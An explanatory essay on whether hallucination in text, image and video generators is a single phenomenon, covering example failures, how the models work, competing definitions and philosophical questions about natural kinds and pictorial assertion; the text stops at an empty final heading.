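# Is hallucination one phenomenon across text, image and video generation?

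## The failures, the generators and the tests for one phenomenon

Generative models are AI systems that learn from large collections of text, images or video and produce new material of the same kind. When their output is wrong, people usually call it "hallucination". The word became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and users found that it stated falsehoods as fluently as facts. People now also apply it to misshapen pictures and impossible videos, although definitions vary and some researchers reject the term. Whether these failures are one phenomenon matters most to those who have to prevent them, because a lesson from one failure helps with another only if the two have something in common.

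### Three failures

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that on 11 November 2025 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a closed-end fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and Claude's does not fit the letters. None of the three said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the acronym.

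The second failure is a hand with too many fingers. Popular image generators were already notorious for this error. For *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on hands, using 5,000 photographs from a collection in which 190 people open and close their fingers against a plain white background. The model still drew some hands with six, seven or eight fingers and others with too few, even though these photographs showed hands more clearly than ordinary ones, where hands are often small and half hidden. The generated images were clear, with no blurring or smearing.

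The third is a clip from Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video model, of the Jacobite steam train crossing the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland. The clip shows two tracks where the real viaduct has one, and trains run on the right, although British trains keep left. The engine has a second chimney, the carriages differ in length, and one of them bends as the train rounds the curve.

That clip contains two different kinds of error. The second track is an error about Glenfinnan in particular. Many railway viaducts carry two tracks, so a viewer who had never seen this one would not notice the mistake. The bending carriage would be an error on any railway, and a viewer could spot it without knowing the viaduct. It is safer to compare types of error than to compare "text hallucination" with "video hallucination", which would mix the two kinds.

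The PGGB answers are factual fabrications, which are plausible, specific but false statements by a model. The hand is a malformed output, meaning an image or video whose parts are convincing but whose whole could not be real. The bending carriage is a physical violation, which is generated motion or change that breaks physical law or the continuity of objects when the user did not ask for it. A fourth failure, prompt mismatch, is output that leaves out or contradicts something the user requested. The extra track does not clearly fit any of these categories. It would be a factual fabrication if a video can count as a statement, and a prompt mismatch if the user wanted the viaduct as it really is.

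### How the generators work

Most chatbots run on an autoregressive model, one that produces its output piece by piece and predicts each piece from those before it. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

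p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second piece given the first. To write an answer, the system computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text as input.

The model could produce the PGGB answer as follows. After the words "PGGB stands for", many continuations that begin with P are possible, and perhaps none is much more probable than the rest. Once the model has picked "Polynomial", mathematical words such as "Gaussian" become more probable. The finished phrase is coherent because each word fits the ones before it. The model doesn't look the acronym up unless the developers have connected it to a search tool and it uses that tool. It can also output "I don't know" at any point, since that is another string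 of tokens with its own probability. Later stages of training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer, change all these probabilities but not the token-by-token procedure.

A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. Its training begins with real images, which the program ruins by degrees. At each step it shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little random noise:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

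In this formula, xₜ is the image after t steps, ε is fresh noise from a bell curve, and βₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise enters at that step. After enough steps (a thousand in several of Aithal and colleagues' experiments), practically nothing of the picture is left. To reverse this process, a neural network learns to estimate the noise from a noisy image and the step number. The program generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and using the network's estimate to remove part of the noise at each step. In the standard version, it also adds a small amount of fresh noise before repeating the process, which continues until the image is clean. In a text-to-image system, the network also receives the user's prompt, which influences every step.

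Apart from a scaling factor and a change of sign, the noise estimate is an estimate of the score function, the gradient of the log-probability of the data. The score function gives the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would raise its probability fastest, and each denoising step moves the image roughly that way. No step counts fingers, so when a hand comes out with five, it is because the network's estimates have pushed the pixels towards hands like those in the training photographs.

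Many video generators, including Sora, extend diffusion to time. They treat a clip as a single block of data with height, width and duration, usually in compressed form, fill it with noise and then denoise all the frames together. Because the network processes neighbouring frames jointly, it can learn that a carriage in one frame reappears a little further along in the next, at the same length. It has to learn this from footage, and the procedure includes no separate simulation of a rigid carriage and no map of Scottish railways.

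These pairings of medium and model type are not fixed. Some video generators are autoregressive and produce a clip one frame or one segment at a time. Still images can be generated this way too because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, tokens can encode images as well as words.

### Distributions and their support

All of these systems can be described with probability distributions over outputs. Such a distribution gives every possible output a number from zero to one, and the numbers add up to one. For images, where the possibilities form a continuum, the numbers are densities, but the idea is the same. The training examples come from the data distribution. The model's own distribution gives the probability that the model will produce a particular text or picture. Training brings the model's distribution closer to the data distribution, but in practice a gap remains because the number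 of examples is limited and the network can represent some patterns better than others.

Kalai and colleagues divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors. They define a language model's error rate as the total probability that its distribution gives to the errors, so a model has an error rate before anyone asks it a question.

Aithal and colleagues define hallucination using the support of a distribution, which is the set of outputs to which it gives more than negligible probability. They count a generated image x as a hallucination when q(x) < ε, where q is the data distribution and ε is a threshold that is zero or vanishingly small.

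They illustrate the definition with a toy dataset of black-and-white images, each with three columns. A triangle can appear in the first column, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third, each with a probability of one half. That allows eight combinations, each with a probability of one in eight. A picture with two squares has a probability of zero, so it lies outside the support, however well the model draws each square. A diffusion model they trained on these images still produced some pictures with the same shape twice.

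Whether an output is outside the support depends on the distribution, so anyone who makes that claim has to say which distribution they mean. "Outside the support" is not equivalent to "false" or "impossible". Kalai and colleagues assume in their proofs that training text contains no errors, and under that assumption every false statement does fall outside the support. Real training text contains plenty of errors and fiction, so a popular misconception can lie well inside it. Some people are born with six fingers, so a six-fingered hand may lie outside the support of one collection of photographs and inside the support of human hands in general. Similarly, a second track is normal in railway footage but does not belong in footage of the Glenfinnan viaduct.

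### What "one phenomenon" could mean

Calling the invented acronym, the six-fingered hand and the bending carriage one phenomenon could mean that a single definition fits them all or that they share a cause. It could also mean that they respond to the same remedy, so that an engineer who had learned to prevent one would know how to go about preventing the others. Each meaning provides a different test, and a group of failures can pass one test while failing another.

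Jade is the standard example of such a group. The name covers two minerals that people long took for one kind of stone: jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium. Both are tough, often green and good for carving, so a definition based on those properties fits both and works for jewellers, but their chemistry and crystal structure differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), jade is for this reason not a natural kind (a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests of the people who do the grouping).

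The example suggests that we can easily find a shared definition without learning much from it. John Stuart Mill made this point in the nineteenth century with white objects, which share a property but do not form a kind. Similarly, the definition "output that is wrong" would cover every recorded generator failure, but we would learn nothing more about any of them from it.

Putting things under one definition doesn't guarantee that what we learn about some of them applies to the rest. Suppose a geologist has records of a million pieces of green jade and concludes that jade is green, but every piece turns out to have been jadeite. The records are no evidence about nephrite, the other mineral called jade. Similarly, a thousand careful experiments on invented acronyms in generated text might be no evidence about fingers in generated images.

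*Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) explains why causes should carry more weight than definitions. Boyd was answering the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had objected that a group held together only by family resemblance is made by people rather than nature. Boyd replied that a category must follow the causal structure of the world to be useful for explanation and prediction, and that investigation rather than convention settles its definition. He traced the argument to John Locke. If the inner structure of a substance determines how samples of it behave, then past samples are a guide to the next one only when there is reason to think its structure is similar.

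In Boyd's own account, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, but no single property need be present in every member. The properties cluster because some of them make the others more likely, or because an underlying mechanism keeps producing them together. Generator failures could therefore still form one kind even if one of them lacked a feature that most of the others have.

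Medicine shows how a shared cause is connected to a shared remedy. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells destroy myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres. According to *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson, forthcoming), that one mechanism explains why patients lose vision when the damage reaches the optic nerve, why lesions appear on their scans, and why many of them improve on drugs that dampen immune activity. By contrast, the diagnosis "fever of unknown origin" groups patients who share only a symptom, so knowing what helped one of them is a poor guide to treating the next.

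De Canson also separates two easily confused senses of "cause", the history that leads to a disease and the mechanism at work in it. Smoking can lead to lung cancer in one person and coronary heart disease in another. These are two diseases despite the shared history, because cells divide without control in the first and too little blood flows through the coronary arteries in the second. Generators also share a history, since all of them learn by fitting a distribution to examples, but that alone doesn't show whether they fail through one mechanism or several.

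On a common reading of Boyd's account, a shared mechanism defines each kind, so categories should be corrected to match mechanisms. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, illustrate this rule with psychiatry. If schizophrenia turns out to rest on two mechanisms, doctors should split it into two disorders, and if major and minor depression turn out to rest on one, doctors should merge them. The philosopher Carl Craver doubts that anyone can apply the rule without some human choice. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), he argues that convention helps determine which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism stops and the next begins.

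One difficulty that Onishi and Serpico draw out of Craver's argument is that a mechanism can be described at any level of detail, from a bare schema to a full inventory of parts, and the number of mechanisms may change with the level. For generators, the schema "the model gives probability to outputs that the data distribution excludes" could cover both an invented acronym, when the data is idealised as error-free, and a sixth finger. A detailed description would involve tokens for the acronym and noise estimates over pixels for the finger. The schema and the detailed descriptions can all be accurate, and which to use depends on what the person asking wants to do.

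Some philosophers would drop the demand for a mechanism. Matthew Slater holds that a cluster of properties is sufficient if it is stable enough to support prediction, whatever keeps it stable. Chemical elements are a difficult case for those who require a mechanism, because having a fixed number of protons is a state of affairs, not a process. On Slater's view, the failures of generators could count as one phenomenon if the features of one reliably predicted the features of the others, even with no known cause. Onishi and Serpico think this standard is too weak, arguing that some scientific inferences make sense only if we assume an underlying process.

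The remedy test avoids part of Craver's difficulty, because a person choosing safeguards already has a purpose, and that purpose determines how much detail matters. If one intervention prevents two failures, the differences between them may not matter for that purpose. But the test can mislead in both directions. Paracetamol lowers fevers with many different causes, and a careful human checker can catch errors of every type in any medium, but neither fact points to a common mechanism. A difference in response doesn't prove a difference in kind either, since de Canson notes that people with the same presentation of multiple sclerosis can react differently to the same treatment. The most informative remedies interrupt a particular mechanism. When one of these works on two failures, the most likely explanation is that both depend on that mechanism.

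Under any of the tests, some of the failures might belong to one phenomenon and others might not. The sixth finger and the bending carriage might share a mechanism that isn't involved in the invented acronym. The second track at Glenfinnan might have more in common with the acronym than with the bending carriage, which appears near it in the same frame.

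## Finding what an output is measured against

Judging whether an output is wrong, as with the second track at Glenfinnan, requires a reference to check it against. The reference may be a source text, an input image, the user's prompt, the facts of the world or the training distribution. Researchers have written about machine "hallucination" for about forty years and have changed the reference repeatedly. They first used the word for something they wanted, and only later for unwanted outputs.

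### Detail that researchers wanted

The term "hallucination" goes back at least to a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) set out to design a neural network that would clean up fingerprint images. A computer can match two prints by their minutiae, mostly the points where a ridge branches or ends. A raw print contains many false minutiae, because sweat pores leave holes in the ridges and stray marks bridge the valleys between them. The network would first turn random input into clean patterns that looked like fingerprints, a stage Mjolsness called "hallucination". After some changes, it would then turn a real, noisy print into a similar pattern without the noise.

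In that first stage, the output could be judged only by how closely it resembled fingerprints in general, because it did not represent any particular person's print. A particular print became the reference only in the second stage, which Mjolsness got to work for idealised one-dimensional slices across the ridges but not for full prints. An image generator that starts from noise and receives no prompt has much the same task as the hallucinating network.

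Baker and Kanade (1999), in *Hallucinating Faces*, brought the word "hallucination" to photographs. They wanted to enlarge faces from surveillance cameras, which often occupy only a few pixels. A conference paper with the same title (Baker and Kanade, 2000) started from faces as small as 12 by 16 pixels and produced images of 96 by 128, which have 64 times as many pixels. Almost all of the detail in the larger images has to come from somewhere other than the input. At each point of the face, the program finds the training photograph that looks most like the input there at low resolution, and copies from it how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. It then computes an image that comes as close as possible both to matching the copied brightness changes and to reproducing the small input when its pixels are averaged down. Baker and Kanade described the extra pixels as hallucinated,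 and used the term for a successful result.

They could measure that success because they had made the small images by shrinking larger photographs. The score was the average difference between the pixels of the enlarged face and the original. With about 5,000 training samples, the program beat a standard interpolation method on nearly all of 100 test faces. On miscellaneous pictures, mostly of outdoor scenes, it did worse than interpolation.

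A real surveillance camera provides no such original. The program can still make the output agree with the small input and with faces in general, but nobody can check whether the eyebrows belong to the person who walked past. Baker and Kanade acknowledged that enlargement adds no new information, but they expected people who saw the enlarged face to be much more confident about whether they had met the person. In 2000 this added confidence was a reason to use the method. People now complain that chatbots fill gaps with typical detail and leave the reader more confident than the evidence allows.

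*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) traces this positive use of "hallucination" from Baker and Kanade's work on faces to later work on images, such as inpainting, where a program fills in a missing part of a picture. It leaves out the work on fingerprints.

### Output that departs from its source

Translation researchers began using "hallucination" as a criticism. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared neural German-to-English systems trained separately on law, medicine, information technology, the Koran and subtitles. When each was given the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), the information-technology system returned "Switches to paused" and the Koran system returned "Take heed of your own souls". Older statistical systems also did badly, but they left German words in the output ("Schaue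 by dich around"), so a reader could see that something had gone wrong. The neural output was often fluent, and the researchers worried that its "hallucinated content" would mislead people who only wanted the gist of a text.

"Take heed of your own souls" is a command, so it is neither true nor false. It is also the sort of sentence one would expect from a system trained on the Koran. It is wrong only as a translation of that German sentence, so neither a fact-check nor a comparison with the training text would have caught the error. In a milder case from the same paper, the police close in on a man in the German sentence but stab him in the English translation. The English sentence makes a claim that could happen to be true, but it would still be a mistranslation.

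In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues explicitly applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material" and found that many common variants of neural machine translation could produce them. According to *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the problem is more pronounced when the input comes from a different field than the training text, as it did with the subtitle.

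Even within translation, researchers have used more than one reference. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) separates natural hallucinations from hallucinations under perturbation. To find the latter, a tester alters the source sentence, has the system translate both versions and checks whether the translations differ drastically. The reference is the system's own translation of the unaltered sentence. A tester who can't read the source language can apply this check, but a system that gave the same unrelated sentence both times would pass it. Natural hallucinations occur with unaltered input, and a tester finds them by comparing the translation with the source.

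For captions, the source is a photograph. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, describe a model that captioned one picture "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The picture contains no bench. To count such errors they devised CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which comes in two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

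CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

The caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench. One of these three objects is absent, so CHAIRᵢ is one third. Its only sentence names an absent object, so CHAIRₛ is 1. Rohrbach and colleagues tested several models on a standard set of photographs and found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named at least one absent object, depending on the model. CHAIR does not count omissions, on the grounds that a caption is a summary and need not list everything in view.

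CHAIR compares a caption with a partial human record of the photograph, not with the photograph itself. The record covers 80 types of object and combines two lists, one from labels that annotators attached to regions of the picture and the other from captions that people wrote for it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both because either list alone would make CHAIR report hallucinations in correct captions. The labels include "dining table", but people also call a coffee table a table, and people who write captions leave out much of what they see.

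The choice of reference also affected how models behaved after training. Standard caption scores measure how closely a caption resembles the ones people wrote. On one of these, CIDEr, the caption with the invented bench scored 0.87, while another model's caption without a bench scored 0.54. When developers trained models directly to raise CIDEr, hallucination often increased. The training brought captions closer to the way people describe such scenes, but in one model the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the photograph rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

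A text summary is measured against the document it summarizes. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) ran a large-scale human evaluation of several neural systems that write abstractive summaries, which put a document into new words instead of copying its sentences. The systems were highly prone to adding content that was unfaithful to the document. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which combine information from the document in ways the document does not support, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add information the document does not contain.

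*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with an invented news story in which TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected. A summary that says TechCorp beat expectations contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary added that TechCorp has its headquarters in Denver, which the story does not mention, that would be an extrinsic hallucination even if it were true. Many later writers use slightly different definitions, in which intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source and extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it, but a true statement can be a hallucination under these too.

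### Facts and training data as references

Someone who asks a chatbot what PGGB stands for supplies no document, so the answer has to be checked against facts about the world. Developers were already using "hallucination" for factual errors before ChatGPT. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, the company warned of hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". Newspapers adopted the usage after November 2022, and the Cambridge Dictionary added it in 2023. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces hallucination in almost the same way, as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. The survey covers image and video generators as well as language models, but errors in images, such as a hand with six fingers, are not obviously statements.

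This change of reference reverses some verdicts. The Denver headquarters is no longer a hallucination if TechCorp is really there, and a summary that faithfully repeats a newspaper's mistake becomes one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

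In 2024, Aithal and colleagues judged generated images against the data distribution. Their generator produced triangles, squares and pentagons without a prompt and depicted no particular scene, so there was little else to check its images against. Mjolsness had used a similar reference, a class of patterns, four decades earlier. But Mjolsness said a network hallucinated when it turned noise into a convincing member of the class, whereas Aithal and colleagues say a generator hallucinates when it turns noise into something outside the class. Chen and colleagues cite the 2024 work as a sign that researchers now judge images by their agreement with the prompt, although the experiment used no prompts.

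Liu and colleagues begin their history with machine translation, which they credit with the original notion of hallucination, but the term was used in vision some thirty years earlier. In 1986, the hallucination stage for fingerprints had no source to depart from, and in 1999 researchers invented detail in faces on purpose. Starting with translation makes the history look tidier than it was, as though researchers had one idea, departure from a source, and gradually widened "source" to include the whole world.

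### Three definitions

The framework of Liu and colleagues, which first appeared in December 2025 and which they revised in June 2026, is an attempt to bring these uses under one definition. An evaluator has to specify four things. The reference world model is a formal account of what is true for the task. The view function determines which part of that world the system can see. The conflict policy determines which source wins when two disagree. Finally, the evaluator breaks the output into a set of separate claims. A truth function then marks each claim true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false:

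y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for some claim c in C(y)

In this formula, x is the input, y is the output, C(y) is the set of claims in the output, and T is the truth function, which depends on the reference world and the conflict policy.

In chess, a simple case, the reference world consists of the possible positions, the record of moves and the rules. Suppose a model is asked about a position and outputs the claim that White can capture the black queen in one move. If a pawn blocks the capture, the claim is false and therefore a hallucination. The evaluator can vary what the model is shown (the board, the board with all earlier moves, or somebody's written commentary) without changing which claims are true. The view function, which determines what the model is shown, does not appear in the formula, but it helps with diagnosis because a false claim about a visible board suggests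 a different problem from a false claim about a hidden one.

Claims can be implicit. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user tells a software agent to press "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to press a Submit button anyway. Liu and colleagues treat the attempt as falsely implying that such a button exists. They call it a planning error if an agent understands the page correctly but chooses a bad action.

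They present the definition as covering the earlier ones, but extrinsic hallucination fits only with an adjustment. The TechCorp story neither confirms nor refutes a headquarters in Denver, so an evaluator would naturally mark that claim "unknown" and pass a summary with no other fault. Maynez and colleagues would count the addition as a hallucination. To reach the same result, the evaluator would have to treat any claim the document does not support as false.

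The formula also doesn't fully match the explanation around it. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling, meaning that the system's picture of the world is wrong. They distinguish this from cases in which a model may register its own uncertainty but answers confidently because training has rewarded confident answers. The formula cannot separate the two because it tests only whether the claims in the output disagree with a reference. An invented meaning for PGGB satisfies the formula in either case.

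The density definition of Aithal and colleagues requires no claims. It counts x as a hallucination when its probability q(x) in the data distribution is below a threshold ε. The threshold is needed because some distributions, such as a bell curve, never quite reach zero. Ten standard deviations from its centre, a bell curve's height is still positive, but it is about 2 × 10⁻²² of the peak, so in practice no sample will ever land there. A small ε places such regions outside the support, which matches common sense.

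This definition is exact when researchers specify the distribution themselves, as Aithal and colleagues did for their toy shapes. Nobody can write down q for photographs of hands, so in practice a person counts the fingers in the picture and relies on general knowledge of hands instead of a calculated density.

With text, the difficulty is that even a true, unremarkable paragraph can have a tiny probability. If it is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of one in five given the ones before it, the whole paragraph has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A threshold low enough to admit it would also admit many plausible paragraphs that are false. The definition does work for text if ε is zero and the training text has no errors, as Kalai and colleagues assume in their proofs.

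Chen and colleagues offer a looser definition that covers both models that describe images and models that generate them. They define a hallucination as any inconsistency between the output and either the input or established world knowledge. Inconsistency with the input is a faithfulness hallucination. Examples are a picture of pears when the prompt asks for peaches, or a triangular clock when it asks for an oval one, which are called prompt mismatch here. Inconsistency with world knowledge is a factuality hallucination, and their examples include a generated laser beam that passes through glass without refracting and a mountain landscape where the prompt should have evoked the pyramids.

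This definition applies whether or not the output makes claims, and it doesn't require estimating a density. The drawback is that "inconsistency" has to cover errors as different as a wrong fruit, a broken law of optics and a misidentified monument.

### Four cases that separate the definitions

The invented meanings of PGGB are hallucinations under all three definitions, because they are false, presumably occur nowhere in real text, and contradict established knowledge. The differences between the definitions may attract little attention because all three give the same result in such clear cases. The definitions give different results when an output is wrong by one reference and right by another.

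| Output | Reference-world definition | Density definition | Input-or-knowledge definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular misconception, common in the data | Hallucination, if the reference is the facts of the world | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| A malformed hand | Hallucination only if the picture makes a claim | Hallucination, if the data are ordinary hands | Hallucination |
| A true fact missing from the data | Not a hallucination | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
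| A fantasy scene that the user requested | Not a hallucination, if the request takes priority | Depends on which images the data include | Hallucination, on a literal reading |

The belief that people use only ten per cent of their brains is false, but people have repeated it so often that it is highly typical under a model trained on ordinary text, so it passes a density test. This is a serious limitation of using the density definition on chatbots, because they are likely to repeat falsehoods that people already believe.

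The six-fingered hand gives nearly the opposite result. It lies outside the support of ordinary hand photographs and conflicts with general knowledge of hands. Under the reference-world definition, the result depends on whether the picture contains any claims to check.

The third case is a hypothetical model trained only on European bird books from before 1697, when Dutch sailors reported black swans in Western Australia. The model writes "Some swans are black". This is true, but no book in the collection contains anything like it, so the density definition makes it a hallucination. One could object that q should be the distribution of real swans, whose support includes black ones. Aithal and colleagues refer in some places to the real data distribution and in others to the training distribution. The difference hardly matters for their triangles and squares, because the same rule generated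 all the data, but it determines whether the sentence about swans counts as a hallucination. If q is the training distribution, a generator that discovered something new would be hallucinating by definition.

The fantasy scene might be a dragon asleep on the Glenfinnan Viaduct. Dragons appear in many paintings and illustrations but not in photographs, so the picture's density depends on whether q covers illustrations. The formula also does not include the prompt. A flawless picture of a cat has the same density whether the user asked for a cat or a dog, so the definition cannot detect a prompt mismatch. One could replace q(x) with the probability of the picture given the prompt, but the data may contain no examples for estimating that probability when the prompt is unusual.

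The dragon raises a different problem for the definition of Chen and colleagues. The output is a hallucination whether the generator draws the dragon, which contradicts world knowledge, or leaves it out, which contradicts the prompt. Chen and colleagues can hardly intend this, so they need a rule for which reference takes priority, such as the conflict policy of Liu and colleagues. That policy would put the request first for a fantasy picture but the facts first for a textbook diagram of the viaduct, where the same dragon would be a hallucination.

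### How much the evaluator has to choose

One objection to this flexibility is that evaluators can reach almost any verdict if they may choose the reference world, the conflict policy and how to divide an output into claims. The single definition then starts to look incomplete, because it leaves those choices open.

Liu and colleagues accept much of this. They write that whoever designs the test must still decide how to extract claims. Hedged statements make this difficult because "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true". They place hedged statements outside their framework unless the model commits itself to something checkable, such as a probability of 70%. They also accept that the policy for handling conflicts between sources may be subjective, and they do not assume that every task has one correct order of precedence. Nobody has a complete reference world for open questions,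 so an evaluator has to use something bounded and dated, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The test then measures consistency with that reference, and it measures truth only so far as the reference is right. A chatbot that repeated the ten per cent myth would pass if the snapshot repeated it too.

They reply that every test of free-form output already involves these choices, and that most designers make them without saying so. Stating the choices lets other people inspect the labels and compare results. This is persuasive as a point about measurement. Rohrbach and colleagues had to decide whether a coffee table counts as a "dining table" before they could report any rate of hallucination, and readers who know how they decided can interpret the percentages better. A claim that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40% means little until the reader knows which reference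 the testers used.

The reply gives less support to the idea that all these failures are one phenomenon. Once the evaluator has specified what the definition leaves open, the cases share the fact that an output disagrees with a chosen reference. That is more precise than "output that is wrong", but it has the same weakness as Mill's class of white things, which have little in common besides being white. Liu and colleagues note that a model might become more faithful in its summaries and less accurate in its facts, because the two tests use different reference worlds. That result would be baffling to an engineer who took "hallucination" to mean a single fault.

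An evaluator who applies the formula to a picture must also decide, before anything else, whether it contains any claims. A paragraph usually contains some, even if evaluators disagree about how many. If a generated picture of a hand contains none, extra fingers don't make it a hallucination under this definition, because there is no claim that could be false.

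## Judging whether a picture or video makes a claim

A false claim needs content that could be true or false and someone who puts that content forward as true. The sentence "The Glenfinnan Viaduct carries two tracks" means the same in a guidebook as in a novel, but only the guidebook's author claims that the real viaduct is like that. In the novel, the sentence can be wrong about the real viaduct without being a false claim. A generated picture must meet the same two requirements to make a false claim, and philosophers disagree about whether any picture can.

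### Depicting and asserting

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of a picture of a boxer in a particular stance, which could be used to tell someone how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood. Nothing in the picture determines which of these is meant, but words can mark the difference ("Stand like this", "He stood like this"). In a sentence, a speaker also picks out something to say about the subject, whereas a picture of a hand shows the fingers, skin, light and background all at once without marking any of them as the point. This suggests that pictures only depict, and that people need words to assert anything.

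Prominent definitions of lying fit this view because they require a liar to say something the liar believes is false. If saying something takes words, nobody can lie with a picture alone. Oxford University Press's *How pictures can lie* (2019) tests these definitions on a newspaper front page. On 9 August 1997, the British newspaper The Mirror printed an edited photograph in which Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed faced each other and seemed about to kiss. In the unedited photograph, Fayed was facing in a different direction. Under these definitions, The Mirror misled its readers but did not lie, much as a person who packs bags to make the neighbours expect a journey misleads them without lying.

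The essay rejects that verdict because The Mirror could not truthfully deny having claimed that the two were facing each other. Suppose Anne asks Bert whether he is going to a party. Bert plans to go after a late shift but wants to hide this from her. If he answers "I have to work late", he can later insist, pedantically but truthfully, that he never claimed he would stay away. He could not insist on this if he had answered "I'm not going", and The Mirror was in the same position. The essay concludes that to lie is to commit oneself to something one believes to be false, and that people can do this with photographs as well as with words.

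Ordinary usage gives this some support. In *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023) asked 623 people to judge cases of insincere communication, some in words and some in pictures. The results indicate that the everyday meaning of "lie" covers pictures. But people also use "lie" loosely for almost any deception, including the packed bags, so the finding is strong evidence only if the participants had the narrower meaning in mind.

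For generators, assertion matters more than lying. A liar must believe the claim is false, but someone who shares a doctored photograph in good faith also makes a false claim. We can therefore ask whether a generated picture makes a false claim without deciding whether the generator believes anything.

The pixels alone can't show whether a picture or video makes a claim. In *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*, Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023) argue that people can make false assertions with accurate, unedited pictures. For example, someone could caption a genuine photograph of a different viaduct "Glenfinnan". Lewerentz and Viebahn also discuss true assertions that still seem fishy, such as those made with outdated pictures. A hotel might advertise its pool with a ten-year-old photograph when the pool still looks the same. A generated picture that happened to match the real Glenfinnan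 viaduct perfectly would have a similar flaw if someone passed it off as a photograph, because no camera would have recorded the scene.

### Illustrations and records

A painted portrait of one of two identical twins depicts the twin the artist meant to paint, but a photograph depicts the twin who stood in front of the camera, even if the photographer thought it was the other one. Philosophers call the rule that settles such cases a picture's standard of correctness. Some base it on the maker's intention and others on the source of the information in the picture. Newall (2011), in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, argues that photographs and other pictures have different standards, but that a single underlying rule determines both.

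Generated images don't fit clearly on either side. *Deepfakes and depiction* (2023) groups deepfakes with drawings and paintings, on the grounds that their makers have a similar degree of control. On this view, a deepfake depicts a person only if its creator intends it to. *Depiction and synthetic images*, by contrast, treats AI-generated images as strong counterexamples to the idea that intention sets the standard. This is plausible because a user who types "a steam train on a viaduct" probably doesn't intend any particular number of chimneys. One option the paper considers is that such images don't depict anything.

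Magnus (2024), in *Generative AI and Photographic Transparency*, notes that the content of generated images, like that of photographs, does not depend on what the user believes. A camera pointed at the Glenfinnan viaduct records one track even if the photographer is sure there are two, and a generator may draw two tracks for a user who knows there is one. But the photograph depends on the viaduct, while the generated image depends on the prompt, the training data and random noise. A photograph can show somebody the viaduct, whereas a generated image can at most be a way of telling them about it, and the viewer then has to trust whoever is doing the telling. Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, argues that realistic synthetic media reduce people's ability to show one another things, even if they add ways of telling.

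An illustration made to order usually isn't a claim about the world. If a user asks for a picture of a hand holding a rose for a birthday card, the reference for judging the picture is the user's request. A sixth finger spoils the card, but the user hasn't made a false claim about hands to the person who receives it.

Chatbots differ from image generators mainly in what people normally ask of them. When a user asks what PGGB stands for and a chatbot invents a phrase, it presents that phrase as the answer. But a chatbot that makes up a company called PGGB for a short story is not claiming that the company exists, and a system that responds to "What does the Glenfinnan Viaduct look like?" with a picture has given an answer, which may be wrong.

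### What a scanner measures and what an algorithm adds

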